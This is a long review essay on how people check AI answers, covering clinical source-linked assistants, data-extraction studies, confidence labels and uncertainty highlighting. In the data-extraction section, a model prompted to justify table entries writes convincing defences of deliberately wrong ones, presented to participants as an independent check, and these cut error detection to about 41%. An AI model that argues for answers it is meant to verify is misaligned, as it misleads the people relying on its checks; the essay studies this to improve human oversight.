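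CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. It is well behind today's best models, and even behind GPT-5. With retrieval, GPT-5 scored 80.5% on the newer case reports and Llama-4 Scout scored 62.2%. A better model would give doctors fewer wrong answers, but doctors might be no better at rejecting those that remained. They might even be worse at it if the better model's mistakes came with better-chosen passages.

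### Other trials with clinicians

Early evaluations of source-linked assistants mostly asked doctors for their opinion of the answers, with mixed results. *Almanac* (Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2023) found that its assistant's cited answers were more factual than ChatGPT's by 18 percentage points on average, but doctors preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time. In a later randomised study by Carl and colleagues, summarised in *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, doctors rated a source-linked urology assistant as easier to verify than ChatGPT and trusted it more. Neither result shows whether doctors would have caught a mistake in the answers.

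Trials that score the doctors' own work are more informative. *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI* (Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned doctors to answer clinical questions either with an assistant that traces its answers to sources or with ordinary search. Specialists who didn't know which method had been used gave the assisted answers a median validity score of 2.83, against 2.46 for the others. The two groups took about the same time. But only 71 of the 202 doctors who began the trial finished it, which could bias the comparison if different kinds of doctors dropped out of each group. After adjustment for the doctors' backgrounds, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

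Scout, an assistant at Duke University's hospitals, searches a patient's record and attaches a citation to every claim, with the relevant extract on a card. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinical staff complete ten cases each, five with Scout and five with the record system alone. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. Senior physicians scored the finished work without knowing whether the staff had used Scout, and rated the work done with Scout no less accurate and somewhat more complete.

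This result is better than CORA's in one respect, because the staff worked faster with no measurable loss of quality, even though they had to verify Scout's answers. Citations may also suit finding something in a record better than they suit diagnosis, since a reader can see at a glance whether a note lists a medicine. But Gao and colleagues scored only the final product. They didn't count how many mistakes Scout made during the trial or how many of them the staff caught, so we can't tell whether the quality was due to an accurate tool or careful readers. The staff themselves felt they had performed slightly worse with Scout.

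In a separate check of Scout's outputs for five patients, an automatic judge flagged 17 of 187 claims, but human reviewers found that the record did support 11 of the 17. The real problems included claims that relied on old findings that a newer note contradicted. A clinician who opened the citation for such a claim would find a genuine note that agreed with it.

The largest of these trials, reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), gave 101 general physicians in the United States real questions that other doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a GPT-5.4 chat, and two with any tool they liked, including commercial assistants that cite medical literature. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians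 often left out sound recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, which is the opposite of the failure Chanda and colleagues emphasise. With the missing recommendations added, the plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own and the AI's. Physicians who used the chat exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average.

The GPT-5.4 chat wasn't a source-linked tool, and in the third condition the physicians chose their own tools, so the trial can't show whether citations would have persuaded them to accept more advice. CORA's results suggest that they might, since doctors there adopted correct advice more than twice as often when they found a citation convincing. Wu and colleagues also tested AI systems by themselves, and the four commercial tools with retrieval made the fewest potentially severe errors. Across all the systems, though, more than 80% of severe errors were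 omissions, such as leaving out a test or treatment that the answer should have recommended. Better citations wouldn't solve this problem, because a citation can help a doctor check only the recommendations that an answer includes.

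## Checking extracted data: source passages compared with AI explanations

Every doctor in the CORA study saw the same kind of display, so the results can't show whether different help would have worked better. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of help for checking extracted data, giving each to a separate group of people. In data extraction, a language model picks out facts from documents and enters them in a table. Researchers use it to review scientific studies, and lawyers use it to sort large collections of files. An entry is correct if it matches the document, so in this task a supported entry is also correct.

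### Three ways to check an entry

The researchers took three articles about threatened animals from The Conversation, which publishes science articles for general readers. A language model filled in five fields for each article: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All 15 entries were accurate, so the researchers had the model write a plausible but wrong version of each. One article reported that feeding carrion to predators had cut nest predation among capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong entry gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

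Each of 162 US adults judged 15 entries, about 30% of which were wrong. A third of the participants could open and search the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, and the rest saw an AI explanation of the entry. The last two groups could not open the article.

To choose the paragraphs, the researchers used BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The query here was the name of the field plus the entry. Each shared word adds to a paragraph's score:

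*score for one word = rarity × f × (k + 1) ÷ [f + k × (1 − b + b × L)]*

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph, and *L* is the paragraph's length divided by the average length. Rarity is higher for words that fewer paragraphs contain. The settings *k* and *b* are often about 1.2 and 0.75. In a paragraph of average length, a word that occurs once adds its rarity to the score, while a word that occurs five times adds only about 1.8 times its rarity, so a paragraph can't reach the top just by repeating one word. Unlike embeddings, BM25 matches words rather than meanings, so a search for "drone" would miss a paragraph that mentions only "unmanned aircraft".

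### Explanations saved time but hid errors

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Average time for a right judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Wrong entries caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct entries rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

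The first three rows are published averages. The last two follow from the first two if exactly 30% of the entries were wrong. Accepting a correct entry raises accuracy and acceptance equally, so any difference between them comes from the wrong entries:

*share of wrong entries accepted = (30% − accuracy + acceptance) ÷ 60%*

For the explanation group, this gives (30 − 80.8 + 86.5) ÷ 60, or about 59%, so these participants caught only about 41% of the errors. Irons and colleagues confirmed in their own tests that this group did significantly worse on wrong entries than either of the others.

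The errors that people with explanations missed do not show up in average accuracy, because these people made up for them by rejecting almost no correct entries. The three groups' scores were close enough for chance to explain the differences (*p* = 0.08). People with explanations were as confident as the others, at 4.2 on a five-point scale. They trusted the AI that had filled in the table more than the other groups did, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people given the whole article and 4.3 among those given passages. Its entries were equally faulty in all three groups.

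The problem would be even harder to see with a more accurate model. Suppose a table has 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong, and people catch and reject entries at the rates estimated above. With explanations, they would miss 30 errors and reject 18 correct entries. With passages, they would miss ten errors but reject about 150 correct entries. Explanations would give higher average accuracy, at 95% compared with 84%, but leave three times as many errors in the table. Which is better depends on what happens to rejected entries. Passages are safer if someone looks up those entries in the full document, but if the program deletes them, the table loses a lot of good data.

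People given source passages were about as accurate as people given the whole article and took about 28% less time, so Irons and colleagues reasonably recommend passages as a compromise. This advantage may not hold for complicated entries. The kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy on the two simple fields, location and technology. On the other three, which required a list or a summary, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

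Irons and colleagues speculate about why the passage group rejected so many correct entries. Three paragraphs may not contain everything in a summary, and participants may have rejected an entry when they couldn't find part of it.

The figures also reflect only people who used the help, because the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened it and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. Professional data curators might be more careful than these paid volunteers, but they might also be more tired after the first few hundred entries.

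### The prompt asked for a defence

To generate the explanations, the researchers gave the model the article and the entry and told it to "Be clear and justify why this answer is appropriate." They gave this instruction even when the entry was wrong, which pushed the model towards defending whatever was in the table. Sometimes the model explained why the entry was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations.

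Participants didn't know this. Their instructions said "A different AI will check the answer" and that it would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. This misleading description partly explains the high acceptance rate, because someone who believed that an independent checker had read the article and approved the entry had good reason to accept it, especially without access to the article.

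The experiment shows that it is dangerous to ask a model to justify an answer and then present the result as a check, but it doesn't show that all AI-written help has this problem. A model asked to decide whether the article supported the entry would probably have rejected many of these errors, since they contradicted a short article. The result still matters for products, because a careless prompt is enough to make a model justify answers it was meant to check.

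*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation that people find coherent from one that reflects how the model reached its answer. The explanations of wrong entries here could only be the first kind, because the researchers had asked for the errors and no explanation mentioned that.

BM25's query included the wrong entry's words, but it could return only paragraphs from the article, not an argument for the entry. One wrong entry listed drones with thermal-imaging cameras, when the researchers had used camera traps. A search for "cameras" could easily have returned the paragraph that showed the entry was wrong.

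*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool that offers both source passages and AI explanations. It shows the top three BM25 paragraphs with matching words in bold and gives an AI explanation only on request. It also shows how closely each entry matches the source text. Passages may need such marking to be readable. In an eight-person study of another tool, BLIP, one participant said that highlighting sentences and linking them to parts of the answer "helps a lot" (*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, 2026). The CORA results are a reason for caution, though, because highlighting can draw attention to sentences that match the topic but provide no evidence.

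### An earlier warning about persuasive explanations

The danger was already visible with much older models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, using facts from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claim. The other four also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5 based on those passages, both the passages and the explanation, or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

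| What participants saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The rows for people who weren't given the single explanation cover the same claims, so they show how hard those claims were. People given the single explanation were about as accurate overall as people given passages (74% and 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help.

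Showing readers arguments for both sides removed this harm, but also most of the benefit of a correct explanation. Readers had to decide which argument was stronger, and the model could generate a convincing argument for a false claim. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the supporting argument repeated that ranking and the opposing one correctly put him fifth. A reader without another source would have had to guess which ranking was correct.

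GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and a current model would give far fewer wrong explanations, but those that remained might be harder to catch. When people who had only an explanation rejected a wrong one, they did so 41% of the time because it contradicted itself. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers would have one of their best clues less often.

### Fact-checkers who opened the evidence

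A later experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. Its 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw no real explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

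Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the experiment on links in AI search, people opened a link in about 26% of the cases where they could. Putting the evidence on the page probably explains much of this difference, though Warren and colleagues had no comparison group with external links. Their participants' whole task was also to decide whether to rely on a verdict, so they had little else to do.

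Explanations reduced how much people read. In the group without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. But the explanations didn't significantly increase overreliance. People used the wrong prediction in 36% of cases without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty.

Participants sometimes misjudged the evidence even after opening it. They used more than a third of the wrong predictions and rejected 27% of the right ones. The researchers had removed the names of the sources to prevent bias, and some participants looked for other signs of quality. Several treated statistics as a sign that a source was respectable, although unreliable sources can include statistics too.

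### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The experiments differ most in what they compared. Irons and colleagues replaced the evidence with an explanation, whereas Warren and colleagues added an explanation to the evidence. Si and colleagues did both, but their passage group never saw the AI's verdict, so their comparison combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of seeing that verdict.

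| Experiment | With the explanation, people also saw | The comparison group saw | Wrong AI answers that people ended up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | The AI's entry | The entry and three passages | About 59% vs 19% |
| Si and colleagues, explanation alone | Nothing else | Ten passages, no verdict | 65% vs 46% |
| Si and colleagues, both | Ten passages | Ten passages, no verdict | 57% vs 46% |
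| Warren and colleagues, explained verdict | The verdict, its certainty and two documents | The verdict, its certainty and two documents | 39% vs 36% |

The gap between the two groups gets smaller toward the bottom of the table, where their information was more alike. This is consistent with the idea that explanations are harmful mainly when people have nothing to check them against, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

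Warren and colleagues used explanations that quoted or summarised parts of the evidence, and edited them for quality. They suggest that this made it easier to notice when the AI had misread a document. It may have helped, but quoting can't be enough by itself, since participants in Si and colleagues' study often said that quotes had led them to believe wrong explanations.

The amount of reading also differed. Ten passages averaging 188 words come to almost 1,900 words per claim, a lot to read for one true-or-false question. Two documents are more manageable, especially with an explanation that points to the relevant part.

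The answers available to participants also matter. In Warren and colleagues' study, doubtful participants could choose to do more research without knowing whether the claim was true. Si and colleagues' participants had to pick true or false, so doubt alone didn't keep them from answering wrongly. The AI in the newer study also reported certainty below 50% for half of the claims, which may have made people suspicious of everything it produced.

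Finally, the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Explaining the verdict raised the use of wrong predictions by four percentage points, but a rough 95% interval, treating all decisions as independent, runs from a fall of four points to a rise of 12. The increases in the earlier experiment on explanations and links, five points without links and nine with them, are both within that range. Warren and colleagues' result therefore rules out the large harm that Irons and colleagues found, at least under these conditions, but not a moderate one.

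A direct test would give everyone the same answer and the same evidence and vary only the explanation. One group would get no explanation, another would get an argument for the answer, and a third would get an assessment of whether the evidence supports it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring explanations by whether they let people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which could help in such a test. It also finds that improving this score requires bringing in suitable outside information, which is consistent with the benefit of having source passages.

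### PaperTrail: less trust, but the same amount of editing

One passage or explanation for a long answer leaves the reader to work out which part supports what. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tried to solve this by breaking both the answer and its sources into separate claims. Their system for questions about scientific papers works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model extracts every claim from the papers, and a similarity search attaches sentences that may be evidence for it.
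2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits it into claims.
3. The system finds the papers' claims that are relevant to the question and matches them to the claims in the answer.

Users can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and evidence from the papers. Teal cards show relevant claims that the answer includes, and red cards show those it leaves out. The red cards are more unusual because they can reveal omissions, which source links can't. But the system can show only the omissions it finds, and its extraction method recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims in tests on two datasets.

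Twenty-six researchers at NASA, the US space agency, used PaperTrail for one task and a version with ordinary source citations for another. In each, they edited a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations, a statistically significant difference. They did not edit the text more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured this by counting the words people added, removed or replaced:

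*reliance = 1 − (word changes ÷ word count of the longer version)*

The count ignores common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the person changed none of the counted words. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference well within what chance could produce. People who trusted the model more also left more of its text unchanged when they used ordinary citations (a correlation of 0.57). There was almost no correlation with PaperTrail (0.06), so trust was a poor predictor of how much its users edited.

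The tasks gave PaperTrail little chance to change behaviour. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also rated PaperTrail significantly less usable than the simpler version, and another complained of clutter on a small laptop screen. Researchers working with their own papers and a real publication deadline might check more, though they would also be short of time.

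The reliance score also doesn't measure whether the edits were good. Suppose the draft listed a crew of 50 for a proposed Mars base, but the paper listed 36. Correcting the number would change one word, so the score would stay above 0.99, just as it would if the person replaced a harmless adjective. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the final texts. PaperTrail changed people's trust but not how much they edited, and it could have helped them correct a few important errors without noticeably changing the score.

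### Three kinds of explanation, and a question about trust

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) used a separate explanation for each of three qualities of a RAG answer. The first listed the passages the answer was based on, and the second linked each statement to its passage. The third indicated whether the answer covered several aspects of the subject and named any it might have missed.

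The study used 30 questions, each with one good answer and one deliberately poor one. Participants chose which answer they trusted more, or rated the two as equally trustworthy, then saw the same pair with one kind of explanation and chose again. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations (28%) and 165 with them (55%). Because they could rate the answers as equal, the 28% doesn't mean they preferred the poor answer in all the other comparisons. Links for individual statements moved the most choices from the worse answer to the better one (27), followed by lists of passages (23) and notes on coverage (19).

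This is a large improvement, and a more useful result than higher trust overall. But the researchers had made the poor answers themselves, so they could label them truthfully, for example by stating that an answer "has no traceable origin". A real product would first have to detect such faults, and automatic checkers miss many of them. Even with accurate labels, participants didn't favour the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some preferred a poor answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of opinion.

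The 300 comparisons also came from only 21 people, and six of them made 180. Seeing the same pair again with a new label may also have led some participants to think the researchers expected a different choice.

The study measured stated trust, not behaviour. Participants didn't have to use either answer, open a source to settle a doubt or correct a mistake. Trusting the better of two answers is a good start, but most products show only one, and the user has to decide whether to accept it.

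## Confidence labels and highlighting of uncertain text

Someone who sees only one answer needs some sign of how much to trust it. Designers can label the whole answer with the system's confidence or highlight the words most likely to be wrong. People check few answers, so either signal could steer them to the ones that need checking.

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta studied confidence labels. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month, and ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Warren was also the lead author of the fact-checking experiment in which most people opened the evidence.

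### What people think "confidence" means

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that would tell them. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a medicine in ten statements and adds "85% confident". The interviewees' comments suggest four ways to read this:

- There is an 85% chance that the answer is right.
- About 85% of the answer is right, so one or two statements are wrong.
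- About 85% of the answer comes from the cited source.
- The system has already checked the answer.

The last reading is the most dangerous because it removes the reason to check. One participant said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another planned to use the label to decide how much research to do, as a designer would hope. Several people switched between meanings within one interview. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but users probably interpret a bare percentage in different ways.

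In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health questions, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer, while looking for more information online was the most common.

Only 39 of the 1,000 respondents said they never checked. This seems inconsistent with how rarely people click the links in AI summaries, though some may check in other ways. People who rarely check may also remember the times they did more clearly than the times they didn't.

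### An experiment with labels that ignored the truth

In the experiment, each participant looked at one screenshot of a phone chat for at least 30 seconds. The screenshot showed a right or wrong answer to one of three questions.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly, keep out of direct sun | Water every day, place in direct sun |
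| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, without friction | 2 metres per second squared (force ÷ mass) | 8 metres per second squared (force × mass) |
| Usual starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug | 100 mg twice a day | 500 mg twice a day |

One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of five indicators:

- a line of text below the answer giving high or low confidence
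- the same message in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a suggestion to double-check

The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right, so the fivefold overdose was as likely to be labeled high confidence as low. The experiment therefore shows how far people follow a label, but not whether they would benefit from one that reflected the answer's accuracy.

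People rated answers labeled high confidence only slightly more accurate than answers labeled low confidence, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62 on a five-point scale. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the high-confidence label would give the higher rating about 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

Whether the answer was right had a similarly small effect, with right answers averaging 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The two effects seem to have added together, which implies that a wrong answer labelled high confidence and a right answer labelled low confidence both scored about 3.7, so a misleading label was enough to cancel the effect of correctness.

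The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a perfect label. If every right answer had been labeled high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the gap between right and wrong answers would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15. That is still small, though people might follow a label more closely after seeing it prove right many times.

Ratings may also understate the value of a label. Participants saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open a source or ask a follow-up question, and their judgements had no consequences. In real use, a low-confidence label might prompt someone to look up a dose even if it barely changed their opinion of the answer.

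Accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between indicators, or between any indicator and none. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to verbal labels because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages led to slightly less trust than text labels. About half the answers were wrong, so less trust isn't necessarily a bad result.

Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators worked less well on the medical question, where people were more sceptical from the start. The evidence for this is weak, because they found no significant difference between topics in how people responded to high and low confidence in their analysis of accuracy ratings.

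After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones, and the choice of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Wrong answers shown with high confidence caused the largest falls. The researchers conclude that cautious labels may be safer. However, if a product marks most of its answers as doubtful, users have little reason to pay attention to the warnings that are justified.

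### Calibration

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 85% of the answers that a calibrated system marks as 85% confident are correct.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, marking 600 answers as 85% confident and 400 as 30% confident. If it is calibrated, 90 of the high-confidence answers and 280 of the low-confidence ones are wrong. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers would review 40% of the total and encounter 280 of the 370 errors, or 76%. Checking 400 answers at random would turn up about 148 errors.

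Now suppose only 420 of the 600 high-confidence answers are right. The label promises 85% but delivers 70%, so the system is overconfident. A common way to summarise the problem is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between promise and performance:

*expected calibration error = sum over all confidence levels of (share of answers at that level × gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy)*

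Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

A useful confidence score must also separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. The calibrated system in the example is right 63% of the time overall. If it marked every answer as 63% confident, its calibration error would be zero, but users wouldn't know which answers to check. The labels in the Copenhagen and Meta experiment were poorly calibrated and also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, since about half the answers were right at each confidence level.

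Developers can't assume that a model's own probabilities will pass either test. In the drug safety study, for example, accurate translations had higher average uncertainty than inaccurate ones. A score that predicts only whether the source supports an answer can be high even when the source is out of date.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A model can also express doubt in its own words as part of the answer, where a reader can hardly miss it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) summarises an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), which found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance and made people's own answers more accurate. According to Warren and colleagues, the effects depended heavily on the wording.

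Kim, Liao and colleagues found no clear evidence that hedges changed how often people used the sources. People seem to have discounted the hedged answers without checking them more. Discounting an answer works when readers have another good basis for judgement, but it can lead them to reject a correct answer.

The wording also has to be plausible. In the Copenhagen and Meta experiment, the low-confidence physics answer included a warning about possible "disagreement in the math world" over how to calculate acceleration, which few people who remember school physics would find convincing. Verbal expressions of confidence need calibration as much as percentages do, but they are less exact because people differ widely in how they interpret a phrase such as "very confident".

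### Marking doubtful figures in AI search

Highlighting can show people where to look. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested it at Microsoft Research with a shopping task in which participants chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length.

Their first experiment showed why people needed help. On easy comparisons, participants did equally well with an AI search tool and an ordinary search engine, but took half as long with the AI tool. The last comparison included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the back seats up when the task called for the figure with them down. On that comparison, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool. No one who got a wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was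 suspiciously small for such a large car.

The second experiment gave 120 new participants AI answers with or without highlighting. The program highlighted a measurement in red if GPT-3, the model that wrote the answers, had given it a probability of 50% or less. For 47.2 cubic feet, for instance, the program used the probability of "47". One group saw only the red highlighting, and another also saw green highlighting on the more probable measurements.

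| Display | Correct choice on the faulty comparison | Average number of queries on it |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red for low confidence | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red for low confidence, green for high | 58% | 3.6 |

Highlighting at least doubled the share of correct choices, mainly because it led people to ask follow-up questions. Among those who put the whole comparison into their first query, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question about the faulty answer, compared with 2 of 19 without it. People with highlighting also took longer on the comparison with the faulty answer, but they made no more queries than the others on the two comparisons where the answers were sound.

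Highlighting led people in this study to correct more errors, but it did not clearly change how reliable they thought the tool was. They rated its reliability at 4.1 out of 5 without highlighting, and at 3.8 and 4.0 with it, differences that could be due to chance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found the reverse with PaperTrail, which lowered trust without changing how much people edited.

The test was close to a best case, though. Spatharioti and colleagues chose a comparison on which the model was both wrong and unsure, so the red marks usually fell on the error. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on that comparison, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures, whereas a real system might repeat its mistake. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of people with highlighting chose the wrong car.

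### Marking uncertain words in an argument

Highlighting worked less well when people had nothing to check. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often.

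One group saw advice with the uncertain words marked. The program coloured a word or word fragment red if its log probability was below −1 (the model gave it less than a 37% chance of coming next) and pink if it was between −1 and −0.5 (a 37% to 61% chance). Participants had a key that defined red as "uncertain" and pink as "slightly uncertain", with no explanation of how the program had worked this out.

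These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice:

| | No highlighting | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 66% | 52% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 56% | 38% |

The first row is relative AI reliance (RAIR). The second is close to the complement of relative self-reliance (RSR), but it also includes people whose first answer was a different wrong answer.

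Highlighting made people less willing to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. The drop was statistically significant for wrong advice. It was nearly as large for right advice but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.1). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The jar task provides firmer evidence that highlighting can make people follow good advice less closely. Nearly everyone moved at least slightly towards a helpful estimate, with or without highlighting. However, only 30% of those who saw highlighting adopted the estimate almost completely, compared with 47% of those who didn't, a significant difference.

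If the figures for the logic questions are accurate, this kind of highlighting would suit only a fairly unreliable system. It stops users from accepting 18 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, but also leads them to reject 14 of every 100 pieces of right advice that they would otherwise have accepted. The wrongly rejected advice outnumbers the wrong advice avoided once the AI is right in more than about 56% of disagreements. If it were right in 90% of them, then over 100 disagreements users would reject good advice about 13 more times and accept bad advice only about two fewer times. A hospital might accept that tradeoff if the bad advice could kill someone, but it would be a poor one for most products.

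People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and spent longer on it. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly relied on the AI or on themselves than after they had relied on the right one. A plain disclaimer below the advice worked better on these questions.

The difference from the car experiment makes sense because a measurement is either right or wrong, and a shopper can ask for it again. In a logical argument, as in the drug safety translations, the model may assign a low probability to a correct word or a high probability to a wrong one. Highlighting a word in red gives readers a reason to doubt it but doesn't help them find out whether it is wrong.

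### Colouring text by how well the source supports it

A program can also highlight text according to how well the source supports it, rather than how uncertain the model is. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked 208 IBM employees to compare ways of showing these support scores. The designs coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, or added numerical scores. Each design had one version that scored whole phrases and another that scored smaller units, mostly single words.

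In the first of two experiments, participants saw an answer beside its source text. The answer reversed the years of two Beyoncé films and called the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary. Participants liked full colouring of phrases best, and rated ease of checking at 4.74 out of 7 with it and 4.29 with no marks. In the second experiment, which used a medical question and a workplace one, participants again liked full colouring best. They rated ease of checking at 5.03 with it and 4.81 with no marks, a difference that chance could explain.

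Colouring individual words made checking seem easier in the first experiment but harder in the second, where answers were longer and had 17 or 39 marked terms instead of ten. One participant complained that the numbers made the text difficult to read. A design that works for short answers can hinder readers when the text is longer.

The ratings have other weaknesses. Participants always saw the unmarked answer first and then read the same answer six more times, so they may have found the later versions easier to check partly because they already knew where the errors were. In the first experiment, the researchers made the scores by hand. In the second, they made them by comparing the altered answer with a correct version, which a real checker wouldn't have. They didn't measure whether participants found more errors.

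Almost every design raised trust in the AI, even though the first answer was about half wrong. Do and colleagues argue that this was healthy recalibration. People who had missed the errors at first lost some trust when they saw the red marks, and people who had spotted the errors gained trust because the marks were correct. This is plausible, but only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had initially rated the answer as accurate. Some of their drop in trust may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high ratings to be lower the next time.

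In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), the 104 people in the first experiment also rated two ways of linking the answer to the source. One put reference numbers in the answer, and the other highlighted the source passages the answer drew on. Both raised trust but made the answer seem harder to check, with ratings of 3.81 compared with 4.29 for plain text. Some participants said they felt overwhelmed and distracted.

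### Removing doubtful text instead of marking it

In a later experiment, Do and Geyer did measure people's judgements. They gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which human annotators had found 43% of the facts to be wrong. For example, if the move was in doubt in the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", one group would see that part highlighted in orange, and another would see the rest highlighted in blue. A third group would see "[..]" in place of the doubtful part, and a fourth would see a vaguer version, that he moved "to another country in the 1950s". A comparison group would see the sentence unmarked.

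Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open a link to the Wikipedia article.

| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful text highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| Sound text highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful text removed | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful text made vague | 90% | 56% |

Highlighting the doubtful text produced the worst judgements. They were significantly worse than when the text was removed or made vague, but the difference from the unmarked version could be due to chance, as could the differences in link use. Still, given the low rate of clicking, some people may have taken the highlights to mean that the answer had already been checked, like the interviewee who thought a confident system had already verified its answer.

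Removal looks better here than it would in practice. The test statements came from the original biographies, so a statement's absence from the edited version was a clue that it was false. The annotators' labels were also far more reliable than an automatic checker's. When Mulakkayala and colleagues let software decide what to edit, it altered most of the flagged answers that human annotators had found to be clean. A sound claim highlighted by mistake at least stays on the page, where the reader can overrule the software.

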